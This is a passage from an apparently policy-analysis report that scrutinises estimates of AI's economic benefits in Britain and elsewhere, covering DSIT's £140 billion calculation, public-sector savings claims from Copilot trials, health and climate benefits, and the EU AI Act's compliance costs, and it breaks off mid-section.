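Google's payment does not make the estimate wrong, and Public First noted that Google supplied no data of its own and did not endorse the estimates. But Google sells AI, its UK head promoted the £400 billion figure in the foreword, and the report included Google's policy recommendations. One was that the government should assess how new rules affect innovation, because regulators had too little incentive to consider the future benefits of technology. An official using the figure to judge a rule on AI should at least know that Google paid for it and, in the same report, asked the government to give benefits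 more weight. Bdaily's *Artificial intelligence to boost UK economy by £400bn* (2023) also pointed out that the estimate leaves out AI's impact on some jobs and businesses, so it is a gross figure.

### How DSIT converted the OECD range into pounds

The £140 billion figure is much better documented. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its calculation in the UK government's *AI Skills Boost* (2026), an explainer for a training programme. The calculation starts from the OECD range of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year. DSIT needed the effect in a single year, 2030, and could not apply the average rate for six years, because few firms use AI at first and the gains should come late.

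In the calculation's medium case, the share of firms using AI rises from 5 per cent in 2024 to 47 per cent in 2034, and AI adds an average of 0.97 points a year.

1. DSIT assumes that adoption grows by the same proportion every year. After *x* years it is *A*₀ × (*A*₁₀ / *A*₀)^(*x*/10), where *A*₀ is the starting rate and *A*₁₀ the rate after ten years. For 2030, this is 5% × (47/5)^0.6, or 19.2 per cent.
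2. Dividing by the final rate gives the share of the ten-year gain that has arrived: 19.2 / 47, or 40.8 per cent.
3. Ten years of extra growth at 0.97 per cent compound to a total gain of 10.1 per cent.
4. The gain in 2030 is 40.8 per cent of 10.1 per cent, or 4.1 per cent.
5. DSIT multiplies this by the GVA it expects in 2030 without the adjustment, £2,840 billion, and gets £117 billion.

The explainer works through only this case. The same steps reproduce both ends of the published range:

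| | Slow | Medium | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption in 2034 | 30% | 47% | 60% |
| Extra growth per year, in points | 0.39 | 0.97 | 1.27 |
| Adoption in 2030 | 14.7% | 19.2% | 22.2% |
| Share of ten-year gain reached by 2030 | 48.8% | 40.8% | 37.0% |
| Ten-year gain | 4.0% | 10.1% | 13.5% |
| Gain in 2030 | 1.9% | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| Extra GVA in 2030 | £55 billion | £117 billion | £141 billion |

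The £140 billion is therefore the difference between two scenarios for a single year. It can't be added up over several years or compared with the £47 billion, which is a yearly increase.

DSIT's timing assumptions are cautious. If it had applied 0.97 per cent growth for six years, the medium result would have been about £169 billion. With an ordinary S-curve between the same starting and final rates, adoption would have been 22 per cent in 2030 and the gain about £136 billion. DSIT also noted that the OECD range assumes no significant improvement in AI itself.

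### What the baseline and the starting rate do to the result

The formula is less cautious in how it treats existing adoption. Adoption was already 5 per cent in 2024, about a tenth of 47 per cent, so the formula assigns about a tenth of the ten-year gain, or £28 billion, to the starting year. If British firms really were producing £28 billion more because of AI, the official GVA figure for that year already included it. The OECD economists had done something similar when they used the level of adoption in 2034 instead of the rise.

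The published range of £55 billion to £141 billion is better understood as AI's whole contribution in 2030, including what firms had already gained by 2024. Subtracting the percentage gain that the formula assigns to 2024 leaves what AI adds after that year, which is about £36 billion to £110 billion, with £87 billion in the medium case.

For its 2030 forecast, DSIT took 2024 GVA and added 10.6 per cent, the cumulative growth that the Office for Budget Responsibility forecast in March 2025. A related problem is that the explainer does not address whether that growth already includes some benefit from AI, which it may well do. According to Bellon and colleagues, the IMF does include AI gains in its main forecast, adding them gradually as evidence of them appears.

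This hardly changes the £117 billion, because a baseline that is 1 per cent too high makes the result only 1 per cent too high. It matters more if someone adds the result to the forecast, which the OECD economists warned against. If 1 per cent of the £2,840 billion came from AI, adding £117 billion would count about £28 billion twice.

The result is much more sensitive to the starting adoption rate. DSIT read its 5 per cent off a chart in the OECD paper, where the British rate was an estimate. Other measures of adoption are far higher. The government has reported that one in six British businesses used AI in mid-2025, while Bellon and colleagues cite surveys that put it at 34 per cent at about the same time. Public First's *Google's Economic Impact in the UK* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of workers used AI at work at least monthly. These measures count different things, from firms that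 have built AI into their main business to employees who occasionally ask a chatbot for help with an email.

Changing only the starting rate in the medium case gives these results:

| Adoption in 2024 | DSIT's formula, 2030 | After subtracting gains already made by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | £96 billion | £77 billion |
| 5% | £117 billion | £87 billion |
| 10% | £155 billion | £94 billion |
| 17% | £192 billion | £88 billion |
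| 34% | £253 billion | £45 billion |

In the middle column, the more firms already use AI, the more the country appears to gain by 2030. This is odd because, with the 2034 rate fixed at 47 per cent, a country that starts at 34 per cent has little adoption left to come. The right-hand column is more sensible: the remaining gain barely changes between starting rates of 5 and 17 per cent, and falls by half at 34 per cent. Putting a survey of any AI use into the formula would also require a higher final rate, since 47 per cent refers to the OECD's stricter kind of adoption. Even so, the table suggests that DSIT's headline figure depends on a number that nobody has measured.

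### The figures on one scale

Each figure can be restated as the extra output in 2030 alone. For the IMF's 2024 estimate, this means assuming that AI began to add to growth in 2025. For its 2026 estimate, it means assuming that 2030 is the fifth year.

| Source | Headline | Extra output in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, 2024 | £47 billion a year | £170 billion to £280 billion |
| Public First for Google, 2023 | £400 billion by 2030 | over £400 billion |
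| DSIT, 2026 | up to £140 billion a year | £55 billion to £140 billion |
| IMF, 2026 | about 3% after five years | about £90 billion |

The figures do not all use the same prices, but the gaps between them are too large for that to matter much. The two estimates from 2026 agree fairly well, and both are far below the figures the government published in January 2025. In DSIT's rapid case, the gain would not reach £400 billion until about 2034, assuming the economy otherwise grew as forecast. DSIT's range is preferable, mainly because anyone can check it, but it depends on every assumption in the OECD model.

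Public First's 2026 report for Google also gives a figure of £140 billion, but that figure measures the economic activity that Google's products supported in Britain in 2025 and is unrelated to DSIT's estimate.

### How the ranges became "up to"

Reports soon began citing only the upper figure of the IMF's range. When the government commissioned the Action Plan, ITPro's *UK government launches AI 'action plan' to drive national adoption* was already reporting possible gains of "up to 1.5%" a year. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Economic Case for Reimagining the State* also used only the upper figure, though it called the timing highly uncertain. In *Business*, a parliamentary answer, the Treasury minister Livermore (2025) kept "up to" and made the gain conditional on embracing AI "fully and safely", which implies that the benefit partly depends on managing the risks. Intelligent Data Centres,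 a trade publication, presented the possible gain as spending in its headline *UK Government unveils £47bn AI investment plan*.

The conditions on the £400 billion figure were dropped more gradually. Google wrote in *Unlocking the AI-powered opportunity in the UK* (2023) that AI could create over £400 billion "under the right conditions". Clifford left out that phrase. By the following spring, Weinstein (2025) was writing for Google in *AI's potential to tackle the UK's productivity puzzle* that Britain "stands to gain" the £400 billion, although she added that half of it depended on workers adopting AI. Skills England, the government's skills agency, instead weakened the claim in its *Executive summary with introduction and next steps* (2025), changing "over £400 billion" to "up to £400 billion" without any new analysis.

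DSIT's explainer of 28 January 2026 gave the full range and called it "highly uncertain". The UK government's accompanying press release, *Free AI training for all*, said AI adoption was "potentially unlocking up to £140 billion in annual economic output". It omitted the lower figure of £55 billion, the year 2030, the OECD and the warning about uncertainty. It also quoted executives from Google and LinkedIn, who both put the gain at more than £400 billion. Neither document explained why the department's partners expected nearly three times its own maximum.

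In June, ministers fixed some of these problems in the UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026), which restored the range and linked to the method. It still left out the warning, and its phrase "by 2030" could mean either one year's output or a cumulative total.

The January press release announced a plan to train 10 million workers. DSIT separately estimated that if training raised each worker's output by 1 per cent, from an average of about £77,000 a year, the country would gain a little over £7.5 billion annually. This is the estimate of what the programme might change, and it is about one eighteenth of the £140 billion. The UK government called the 1 per cent a cautious assumption, but some courses take less than 20 minutes, and Bellon and colleagues doubt that short introductory courses will be enough to build the specialist skills that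 firms lack most. The £7.5 billion also counts every trained worker's improvement as an effect of the programme, although some of them would have learned to use AI anyway.

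## Savings expected from AI in the British public sector

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review*, published in January 2025, eight days after the Action Plan, estimated that fully digitising public services would bring over £45 billion a year in savings and productivity benefits, or 4 to 7 per cent of public spending. The estimate covers both AI and other digital reform. Unlike the growth figures, which depend on millions of private firms, it concerns organisations that the government funds and can measure. Officials have also tested one AI tool on their own staff.

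### What the £45 billion covers

"Savings and productivity benefits" includes money the state no longer has to spend and staff time freed for other work. Ministers often failed to distinguish between the two. In a press release, the UK government called the total "more than enough to pay for every primary school" for a year, which would be true only if all of it were money.

A parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025) divides the £45 billion total into £36 billion from automating routine tasks, £4 billion from moving services online and £6 billion from reducing fraud. These parts add up to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding. According to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*, the minister Feryal Clark told a Commons committee that £36 billion was the cautious estimate for automation and £72 billion the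 upper one. The upper estimate raises the total to £82 billion. This probably explains the "4 to 7 per cent", since £46 billion and £82 billion are about 4 and 7 per cent of the roughly £1.2 trillion the state spends in a year.

The government has not published how much of the £45 billion depends on AI. Moving services online mostly does not depend on it. The UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026), a guide for officials who write business cases, gives an example in which an online transaction costs 25p, a phone call £4 and a letter £8. If 10,000 callers and 10,000 letter writers switch to the website, the service saves £115,000 without any AI. The £36 billion also includes savings from simpler procedures. The closest figure to an AI total is £30 billion, the sum of the guide's estimates of £6.3 billion for the civil service and £23.7 billion for health, education and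 the police. The second estimate also covers other automation, and the share that needs a frontier model must be smaller still.

Officials began the £36 billion estimate by analysing civil servants' jobs. Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work* reports some of their assumptions, which POLITICO obtained through freedom of information requests. Officials assumed that routine tasks take up 62 per cent of an administrative assistant's time, 48 per cent of an executive officer's and none of a senior civil servant's. They then extended the analysis to the whole public sector, where far more people teach, nurse or repair roads. Central administration budgets make up only 1 per cent of public spending, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research institute, so most of a 4 per cent saving would have to come from elsewhere.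 Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, told MPs that the method was "perfectly good" but also "a guess".

### Turning minutes into pounds

To value an AI tool, officials usually estimate how much time it saves and multiply by what the staff cost:

annual value = share of working time saved × number of staff × annual cost per person

The best-known estimate of time saved is 26 minutes a day per person, from the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), a trial of the AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other Microsoft programs. That is 5.65 per cent of a working day of about 7 hours 40 minutes. Across the 20,000 civil servants in the trial, it equals the time of 1,130 full-time staff, the number the government announced. If each person cost £50,000 a year (an illustrative figure), the time would be worth £57 million.

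The government saves that money only if it employs 1,130 fewer people or avoids hiring that many. Otherwise the wage bill stays the same, and the benefit depends on what staff do with the extra time. They might clear a backlog of benefit claims, or polish a briefing that was already good enough. The formula values the time at full pay in both cases, and would do so even if staff did no work in it. Giles Wilkes of the Institute for Government also expects some rebound, as making work easier creates new demand for it.

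How staff use the time they save can matter more than exactly how many minutes they save. At £50,000 a year, one minute a day is worth about £109 per person. A licence costing, say, £300 would pay for itself with less than three minutes of extra useful work a day, but not if the time were wasted.

In the government's own estimate for the civil service, £5.2 billion of the £6.3 billion is the value of time saved through higher productivity, and only £1.1 billion is lower costs. If the same proportions applied to the £45 billion, about £8 billion would be cash. The guide equates the £5.2 billion with 5.2 million working hours, which would mean that civil servants cost £1,000 an hour. At a more realistic £30 an hour, £5.2 billion would equal about 170 million hours.

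The £6.3 billion saving is 30 per cent of the civil service salary bill, which the guide's percentages imply is about £21 billion. This percentage is more than five times the share of time that staff reported saving in the Copilot trial. Officials estimated the £6.3 billion by having a language model read 200,000 job descriptions and score 1.5 million tasks for how far current AI tools could assist with or automate them. Like the OECD's exposure scores, the estimate is a prediction rather than a measured saving.

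### What the Copilot trials found

The cross-government Copilot trial ran in 12 organisations from October to December 2024, without a comparison group. Near the end, 7,115 of the 20,000 licence holders answered a survey. They chose a range for the time Copilot saved them each day, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to more than an hour. Analysts then averaged the midpoints of these ranges, counting the top one as 60 minutes. About 17 per cent of respondents had noticed no clear saving.

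The people who replied were probably keener on Copilot than the average licence holder. Only 2 per cent of them had never used it, while about a fifth of licence holders were inactive in a typical month. If that fifth saved no time, the estimated saving falls from the equivalent of 1,130 staff to about 900. The Government Digital Service warned that readers should consider the self-reported savings alongside research on their true value, but the UK government's announcement cited "a significant productivity boost" once the results were scaled up.

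The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, studied its own 1,000 licences more carefully in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). Staff kept a diary for a week, noting how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. About 70 per cent of licence holders were volunteers and the rest were chosen at random, and 32 per cent returned the diary. Analysts counted time as lost if nobody used the output, or if people had done the task only because they had Copilot. They still found small savings on most tasks, especially written ones, but scheduling and making images took longer.

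The evaluators found no evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement. But the evaluators interviewed only six of those colleagues and watched only 11 people do set tasks, too few to rule out a gain of a few per cent. They could have learned more by comparing the roughly 300 randomly chosen licence holders with a random group who had no licence, but they drew the comparison group from colleagues whom the users had named.

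The first large comparison came in January 2026. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users from similar grades and business areas, and estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. Users had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, no one had measured their work before the trial, and the times were again self-reported.

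The estimate is also less stable than its margin of error of two or three minutes suggests. The saving was 10 minutes without adjustment for differences between the groups, and 11 after adjustment for characteristics such as grade, age and type of job. It rose to 19 when the economists also adjusted for interest in AI. Their explanation is that enthusiasts tend to spend longer on these tasks anyway, which hides part of the saving. That is possible, but the survey took place after months of use, and Copilot itself may have made people more interested in AI. In that case the adjustment could distort the result.

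It is unclear whether 19 minutes is a daily total. The economists describe it as an average across eight tasks, with savings as high as 26 minutes for finding information and 25 for writing emails. If the eight savings add up, the total is about two and a half hours a day, but 60 per cent of users put their saving at an hour or less. The same users also estimated their total saving directly, and applying the cross-government trial's midpoint method to their answers gives about 37 minutes.

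| Basis of estimate | Minutes a day | Value for 20,000 staff at £50,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Work and pensions users' direct estimates | 37 | £80 million |
| Cross-government survey | 26 | £57 million |
| Work and pensions comparison, all adjustments | 19 | £41 million |
| Work and pensions comparison, no adjustments | 10 | £22 million |

The table treats the 19 and 10 minutes as daily totals and assumes that all the saved time is useful. Three of its four rows come from the same trial.

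In the work and pensions trial, 89 per cent of users said they spent the saved time on other work. Some took on projects they had not had time for. This may well be valuable, but it does not lower the wage bill. The trial covered only central office staff, and nobody in a jobcentre had access. Yet the government's announcement of the 26-minute saving had cited the department's work coaches, who advise jobseekers, as an example of staff using Copilot.

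These trials tested the tools of late 2024 and early 2025. AI models have become much more capable since, so the savings may be larger now, but departments would need new trials to find out.

### Criticism and the government's answers

*Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (Markson, 2026) reports the main objections to such claims in a May 2026 briefing by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body. The institute warned that a single estimate can contribute to decisions worth billions, and that tools that automate these calculations spread the weaknesses of the original study. The government's guide, published a month before the briefing, is a fair example. Its section on AI repeats the 26-minute saving without mentioning that staff estimated it themselves, omits the 19-minute figure, and recommends a ready-made program for scoring job descriptions.

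The institute also objected that many estimates omit the lifetime cost of AI and what else the money could have bought. This applies to the £45 billion estimate, because in April 2025 the government was still working out how much investment the savings would require. Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of the Commons Public Accounts Committee, raised the same problem in the House of Commons' *AI efficiencies* (2026), a letter to the Cabinet Office. He listed licences, training, maintenance and cyber security as costs, and asked how officials had arrived at the "curiously specific" 26 minutes.

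The institute found that most studies measure time or cost and neglect whether services become better or fairer. The two departmental evaluations did cover quality, but they relied largely on Copilot users' opinions. A benefit claimant would care more about whether the decision on their claim was right. The institute's criticism of industry influence is harder to apply to these trials, since government staff ran the surveys. But Microsoft provided the usage data and promoted the results, and The Stack's *HMG sees "£45 billion jackpot" if it gets IT right* reported that the consultancy Bain & Co. had delivered the review containing the £45 billion figure.

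In Global Government Forum's *Measuring up*, the institute described research with social workers in which AI transcription tools showed some promise for both efficiency and the quality of care.

Ministers have defended the £45 billion as a long-term estimate. Clark gave no date for achieving it, but said officials were strengthening the method with academics and intended to publish peer-reviewed findings. The government told a member of the House of Lords that a "sizable proportion" of the savings would be cashable, meaning that budgets could fall, but gave no number. In June 2026 the committee that received Clark's explanation listed hype, including unsupported claims about the £45 billion, among four barriers to digital reform, according to Beyond the Vote's *Rewiring the state* (2026).

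The Treasury has been more cautious with the £45 billion figure and left it out of the 2025 Spending Review. When asked why, the minister Darren Jones replied that it was a long-term estimate, and pointed to a separate target for every department to find savings of at least 5 per cent by 2028–29 (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025). So ministers used the figure to argue for reform but did not base departmental budgets on it.

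### Which claims anyone can check

The 5 per cent target has a date and a quantity, so Parliament can check whether departments meet it. It will be harder to tell how much AI contributed, because departments can also save by cutting services and the 2021 Spending Review set a similar target before these tools existed. The £45 billion figure has no date, and Gilbert doubted that anyone could ever announce that the government had achieved it.

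A claim about Copilot is much easier to test than an estimate of what AI will add to the whole economy by 2030. The government had 20,000 licences for a far larger workforce, so it could have distributed them by lottery and compared cases completed, errors and waiting times in teams with and without them. The result would have been available within months. Officials instead asked users how much time they had saved, and more than a year later they still could not show whether departments were producing more. The estimate for the whole economy also depends on saved time turning into useful output, but across millions of workplaces that the government does not run.

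## Health, climate and other benefits outside GDP

Governments also hope that AI will help people live longer, reduce greenhouse gas emissions and give the public useful services for little or no money. The growth figures and the estimates of staff time cover hardly any of this, because GDP records what a country produces, mostly at market prices. GDP includes the full cost of an unnecessary operation but gains almost nothing when a retired patient survives cancer. Much of the world's pollution has no price. *Measuring the value of “free” digital products for the National Accounts*, from ESCoE, a British research centre on economic statistics, describes the same problem for free services. National accounts mostly record things that people pay for, so a free chatbot adds nothing to them, however useful it is.

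Officials have standard ways to value benefits that GDP leaves out. They measure health gains in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poor health as less, so a treatment that gives someone four more years at half of full health adds two QALYs. Officials then multiply the total by a fixed sum of money per QALY. For emissions, they multiply tonnes of carbon dioxide by a carbon value, which can be based on the damage a tonne does or, as in Britain, on the cost of meeting a climate target. For free services, economists ask people how much they would pay to have the service or accept to give it up. The consumer surplus is the value to the user minus the price.

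An impact assessment can include all of these sums. When they are missing, it is usually because nobody has the evidence to calculate them.

### What 2.4 million chest X-rays show

In January 2026 the UK government reported that AI had assisted with 2.4 million NHS chest X-rays, a third of the total. Radiologists use the software as a second check. By June the count had passed 4 million patients, according to the government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*. Ministers promised £20 million to extend the tools from half of England's hospital trusts to all of them by 2029.

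These numbers count activity, not how many early cancers the software helped to find. The government also said that radiologists now analyse the scans in an average of 4 days, compared with 8 days "for the most complex cases previously". This compares an average with the most complex cases, so it doesn't show how much faster the service has become. A minister nevertheless told patients that the change meant "4 fewer days of uncertainty".

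An estimate of the benefit would look more like this:

health gain = earlier diagnoses due to AI × QALYs gained from each − QALYs lost to false alarms and missed cases

Suppose AI brought forward 500 lung cancer diagnoses among the 2.4 million scans, and each patient gained one QALY. At an illustrative £70,000 per QALY, the gain would be worth £35 million. If the software also sent 20,000 healthy people for a further scan at £150 each, those scans would cost £3 million and cause some needless worry, but the programme would still be clearly worthwhile. If it brought forward only 50 diagnoses, each worth half a QALY, the gain would be £1.75 million, which is less than the cost of the extra scans alone.

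The number of earlier diagnoses is hard to estimate because radiologists would have spotted many of the cancers anyway. Survival times can also mislead, because a patient who is diagnosed a year sooner but dies on the same day they would have otherwise survives a year longer after diagnosis without living any longer. A faster X-ray report also helps only if the next scan and treatment follow quickly. The head of Cancer Research UK said in the government's announcement that faster diagnosis depended on "sufficient workforce, capacity and well-designed pathways".

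The chest X-ray tools came into use through NHS England's *AI Diagnostic Fund*, which provided £21 million for 64 trusts. The government called the technology "proven" when it announced the national rollout. The government's health research funder commissioned an evaluation as part of the fund, according to the Nuffield Trust's *Using artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*. The first phase covered buying and installing the tools, and its summary, *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, acknowledges that researchers know little about the tools' effectiveness and costs in real use.

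Breast screening has better evidence. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. False alarms rose from 1.4 to 1.5 per cent, and the reading workload fell by 44 per cent. In results from 2026, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were found between screenings with AI and 1.76 without, often because the screening had missed them. That difference could be due to chance, so the safest conclusion is that AI support was at least about as good as a second radiologist. Officials could use results like these to estimate QALYs, after allowing for the extra cancers that would never have caused harm.

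### Where the 5 to 10 per cent cut in emissions comes from

The best-known climate claim for AI goes back to *Reduce Carbon and Costs with the Power of AI*, a 2021 article by Degot, Duranton and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a consultancy that sells AI projects. They wrote that "in our experience with clients" AI could reduce emissions by 5 to 10 per cent. They applied those percentages to all global emissions, 53 billion tonnes a year, which gave a reduction of 2.6 to 5.3 billion tonnes. They then multiplied by $80 a tonne, the price BCG expected to pay for removing carbon by 2030, and valued the reduction at $208 billion to $424 billion.

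Neither of the two clients described in the article reached 5 per cent. A steelmaker cut its emissions by 3 per cent and an oil and gas company by 1 to 1.5 per cent. BCG said the steelmaker's cut was small because it had already made its plants more efficient, and expected cuts of 5 to 10 per cent across the steel industry. Even if that is right, large firms with thousands of sensors are a poor guide to global emissions, much of which come from cattle, cleared forests and home boilers.

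Google commissioned and co-wrote a report with BCG, as BCG's *How AI Can Speedup Climate Action* discloses. The report, *Accelerating Climate Action with AI* (Dannouni, Deutscher and colleagues, 2023), repeated the figure of 5 to 10 per cent as a potential cut in emissions by 2030, citing the 2021 article. It defined AI to include "advanced analytics", which covers ordinary statistical methods. Two Google executives, Matias and Brandt (2023), then wrote in *Accelerating climate action with AI* that the new report "shows" this potential. By 2025 Google was presenting the claim to EU policymakers in *The AI Opportunity for Europe's Climate Goals*, which credits it to "studies". Neither the British government nor the EU appears to have adopted the number in its own documents.

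The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, published a more careful estimate in *AI and climate change* (2025). It estimated that existing AI applications would save 1,400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035 if industry, transport and building owners adopted them widely. This is about 5 per cent of energy-related emissions in that year, as quoted in Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). The percentage is similar to BCG's, but the tonnage is a quarter to a half as large, partly because the IEA figure leaves out farming and forests, and the date is five years later. The IEA warned that there was "currently no momentum" to ensure the wide adoption this scenario assumes, and that the effect could be marginal without it. Rebound effects could also cancel the saving, for example if people switched from public transport to self-driving cars.

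An academic paper, *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025), gives a higher figure. It covers power, food and transport, which produce nearly half of global emissions. It estimates that AI could cut these emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, according to LSE's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually*, and concludes that this would outweigh the emissions from data centres. The cut is roughly an eighth to a fifth of the three sectors' current emissions.

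### Subtracting AI's own emissions

The IEA's ratios imply that data centres will emit about 350 million tonnes in 2035 in its main case and about 470 million if AI grows very fast. Subtracting these from the gross saving of 1,400 million tonnes leaves a net saving of roughly 900 to 1,050 million. This somewhat understates AI's net saving because it counts all data-centre emissions, including those from storing files and streaming films.

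*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 update on which the IEA worked with the OECD, uses the same kind of task-by-task productivity estimate behind Britain's £140 billion figure. It finds that the extra growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035, while well-documented AI uses could save about 3 per cent of energy consumption. A government that counts both the growth and the energy savings as benefits should therefore also count the energy that the growth would use, which could cancel out the saving.

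Official estimates of AI's own emissions have been unreliable. In July 2025 DSIT put emissions from AI computing in Britain at no more than 0.142 million tonnes in 2035. Gabbatiss (2026), in *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher*, calculated that this required electricity with less than 2 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, whereas the government's target for 2030 was 50. DSIT withdrew the figure, and its *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026) now gives 34 to 123 million tonnes over ten years, or 0.9 to 3.4 per cent of national emissions. Even allowing for the longer period, the estimate rose about a hundredfold, as Computer Weekly pointed out.

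### Which kind of AI saves the carbon

In *The AI Climate Hoax* (February 2026), the energy analyst Ketan Joshi argued that AI's climate benefits and its pollution come from different technologies. He collected 154 claims of climate benefits from eight prominent sources, including the IEA, Stern and colleagues, Google and Microsoft. About 97 per cent concerned older kinds of AI, such as software that forecasts wind or reads satellite images. Only four claims, all from one Microsoft document, involved general chatbots or similar tools. In one set of projections for 2030, generative AI uses 6 to 14 times as much energy as the older kinds.

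Joshi also found that only 26 per cent of the claims cited published academic research and 36 per cent cited nothing. In one of his examples, Google linked its solar mapping tool to an emissions reduction of 6 million tonnes in 2024, but that was the entire saving from the rooftop panels the tool had helped with, including any that people would have installed without it. Officials should look for this kind of counterfactual error.

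His count is limited because half of the eight sources came from Microsoft, and he classed a chatbot as "traditional" if it drew on a narrow set of documents. Counting claims also doesn't measure the tonnes of emissions saved, and one good application could save more than a hundred weak ones. Stern and colleagues had already offered the main counter-argument, that the total saving is large enough to offset the energy use of all AI. This defends AI as a whole, but it doesn't address Joshi's point that a country could have the wind forecasts without the chatbots.

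The separation may be less clear in future. The IEA's survey of energy companies found that a lack of digital skills was the largest barrier to using AI, and frontier models that write software could help overcome it. They might also help discover better batteries or materials. Both the IEA and the BCG report left such breakthroughs out of their estimates.

### What people would accept to give up chatbots

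The most direct estimate of the value of free AI services comes from a US study, *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026). It surveyed about 1,900 users in March 2026, asking each whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a single amount of money, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share who refused at each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value per user.

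The average valuation was $124.50 a month. Multiplying that by 115 million American users and 12 months gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in mid-2025. The median was about $11, so a minority of users who value the tools very highly account for most of the total.

The result is sensitive to how the economists treated the respondents with the highest valuations. About 12 per cent refused even $500, and the calculation caps each person's value at that amount. On the curve implied by the published average and median, a cap of $200 would lower the total to about $90 billion, and a cap of $1,000 would raise it to about $280 billion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reasonably consider their cap cautious, but survey answers may exaggerate what people would really turn down.

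Nearly half of the respondents used AI for work. Some of the value they reported is probably included in GDP through their output and wages, so adding the $172 billion to a growth estimate would count that value twice. The survey also leaves out harms such as addiction or lost expertise.

Another method values a free service at the price of its paid version, as The Productivity Institute's *Measuring the value of free digital goods* describes. At an illustrative price of $20 a month, a free service with 115 million users would be valued at about $28 billion a year. This method fits the rules of national accounts better, but it doesn't capture the full benefit to users.

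No government appears to have used the $172 billion estimate, or a similar one of its own, to decide AI policy. That could change, since ESCoE's *Productivity growth in the digital economy* describes a project to give statistical offices guidance on valuing free digital services.

### How much the omissions matter

Leaving these effects out probably understates AI's benefits, but the measurable parts are modest. The American surplus equals about 0.6 per cent of US GDP. The same share of the British economy would be about £15 billion a year, including some benefits also counted in wages and output.

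For climate, if Britain cut emissions by 5 per cent, as in the IEA's scenario, it would save about 18 million tonnes a year, based on the national total of about 370 million tonnes that DSIT's percentages imply. Subtracting 3 to 12 million for AI computing leaves 6 to 15 million tonnes, worth £1.5 billion to £4 billion at an illustrative £250 a tonne. Even together, the two sums are much smaller than the £85 billion gap between the ends of DSIT's range for extra output in 2030, £55 billion to £140 billion.

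The health benefits could be far larger, but nobody can say by how much. AI would have to add over 200,000 QALYs a year to be worth another £15 billion, and the number of X-rays doesn't show whether the true figure is close to that. A cure for a common disease could be worth more than all the other benefits combined, which is why some economists treat longer lives as a reason to accept risks from AI.

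A rule on frontier models would affect only some of these benefits. It would not normally cover the software that reads X-rays or forecasts wind, and chatbot users would lose only the improvement in a new model. If that model were worth 10 per cent more to them and a rule delayed it by three months, American users would lose about $4 billion. That figure may be too high, because Nguyen reports in *What is generative AI worth?* that the value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026, and that the total rose to $183 billion only because more people used the tools. Faster research into medicines and clean energy is the benefit most likely to depend on frontier models, but none of these estimates includes it.

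## The European Union's AI Act, costed in 2021 and again in 2025

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, estimated the cost of the AI Act in April 2021, when it proposed the law, and again in November 2025, when it proposed to relax it. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and places most of its duties on "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications, assessing students and running critical infrastructure. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties were due to take effect in stages until August 2027. Both times, the Commission estimated the cost of compliance but put no monetary value on the harm that the Act should prevent. It also left out the duties on developers of frontier models, which lawmakers added after the first estimate.

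### The cost of one system

The 2021 figures come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Commission ordered from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) based their estimates on an average AI system, which they assumed would cost €170,000 to develop. They listed the activities that each of five requirements would involve, such as checking data and holding meetings, and used standard tables from the German statistical office to estimate how many minutes each activity would take.

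The total was 343 hours, or about €11,000 at €32 an hour. Renda and colleagues then added €12,800 for a fifth of an employee's time, €5,000 for security tests and €500 for other purchases. This brought the cost to €29,277, or 17 per cent of the development cost.

| Requirement | Cost per system | Included in the Commission's total? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Yes |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 | Yes |
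| Information for users | €3,627 | Yes |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | No, because the user pays |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | No, because good firms do this anyway |
| All five | €29,277 | €10,780 |

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) counted only the first three requirements, which cost about €10,000. The Commission expected companies to do about a third of that work without a law, so the extra cost fell to between €6,000 and €7,000 by 2025. Renda and colleagues had also allowed for existing practice, but they reduced the full €29,277 by 36 per cent, to €18,629. The Commission's figure is therefore about a third of the one in its own study.

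An analyst can reasonably exclude the cost of accuracy as deadweight, provided they also exclude the resulting safety benefits. Excluding the cost of human oversight is harder to defend. Officials estimated it at €5,000 to €8,000 a year for each system and excluded it because users would pay it. But in the same assessment, they wrote that it makes no economic difference whether the duty falls on the user or the developer, since developers pass their costs on.

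### From one system to the whole market

Officials scaled the cost up in four steps:

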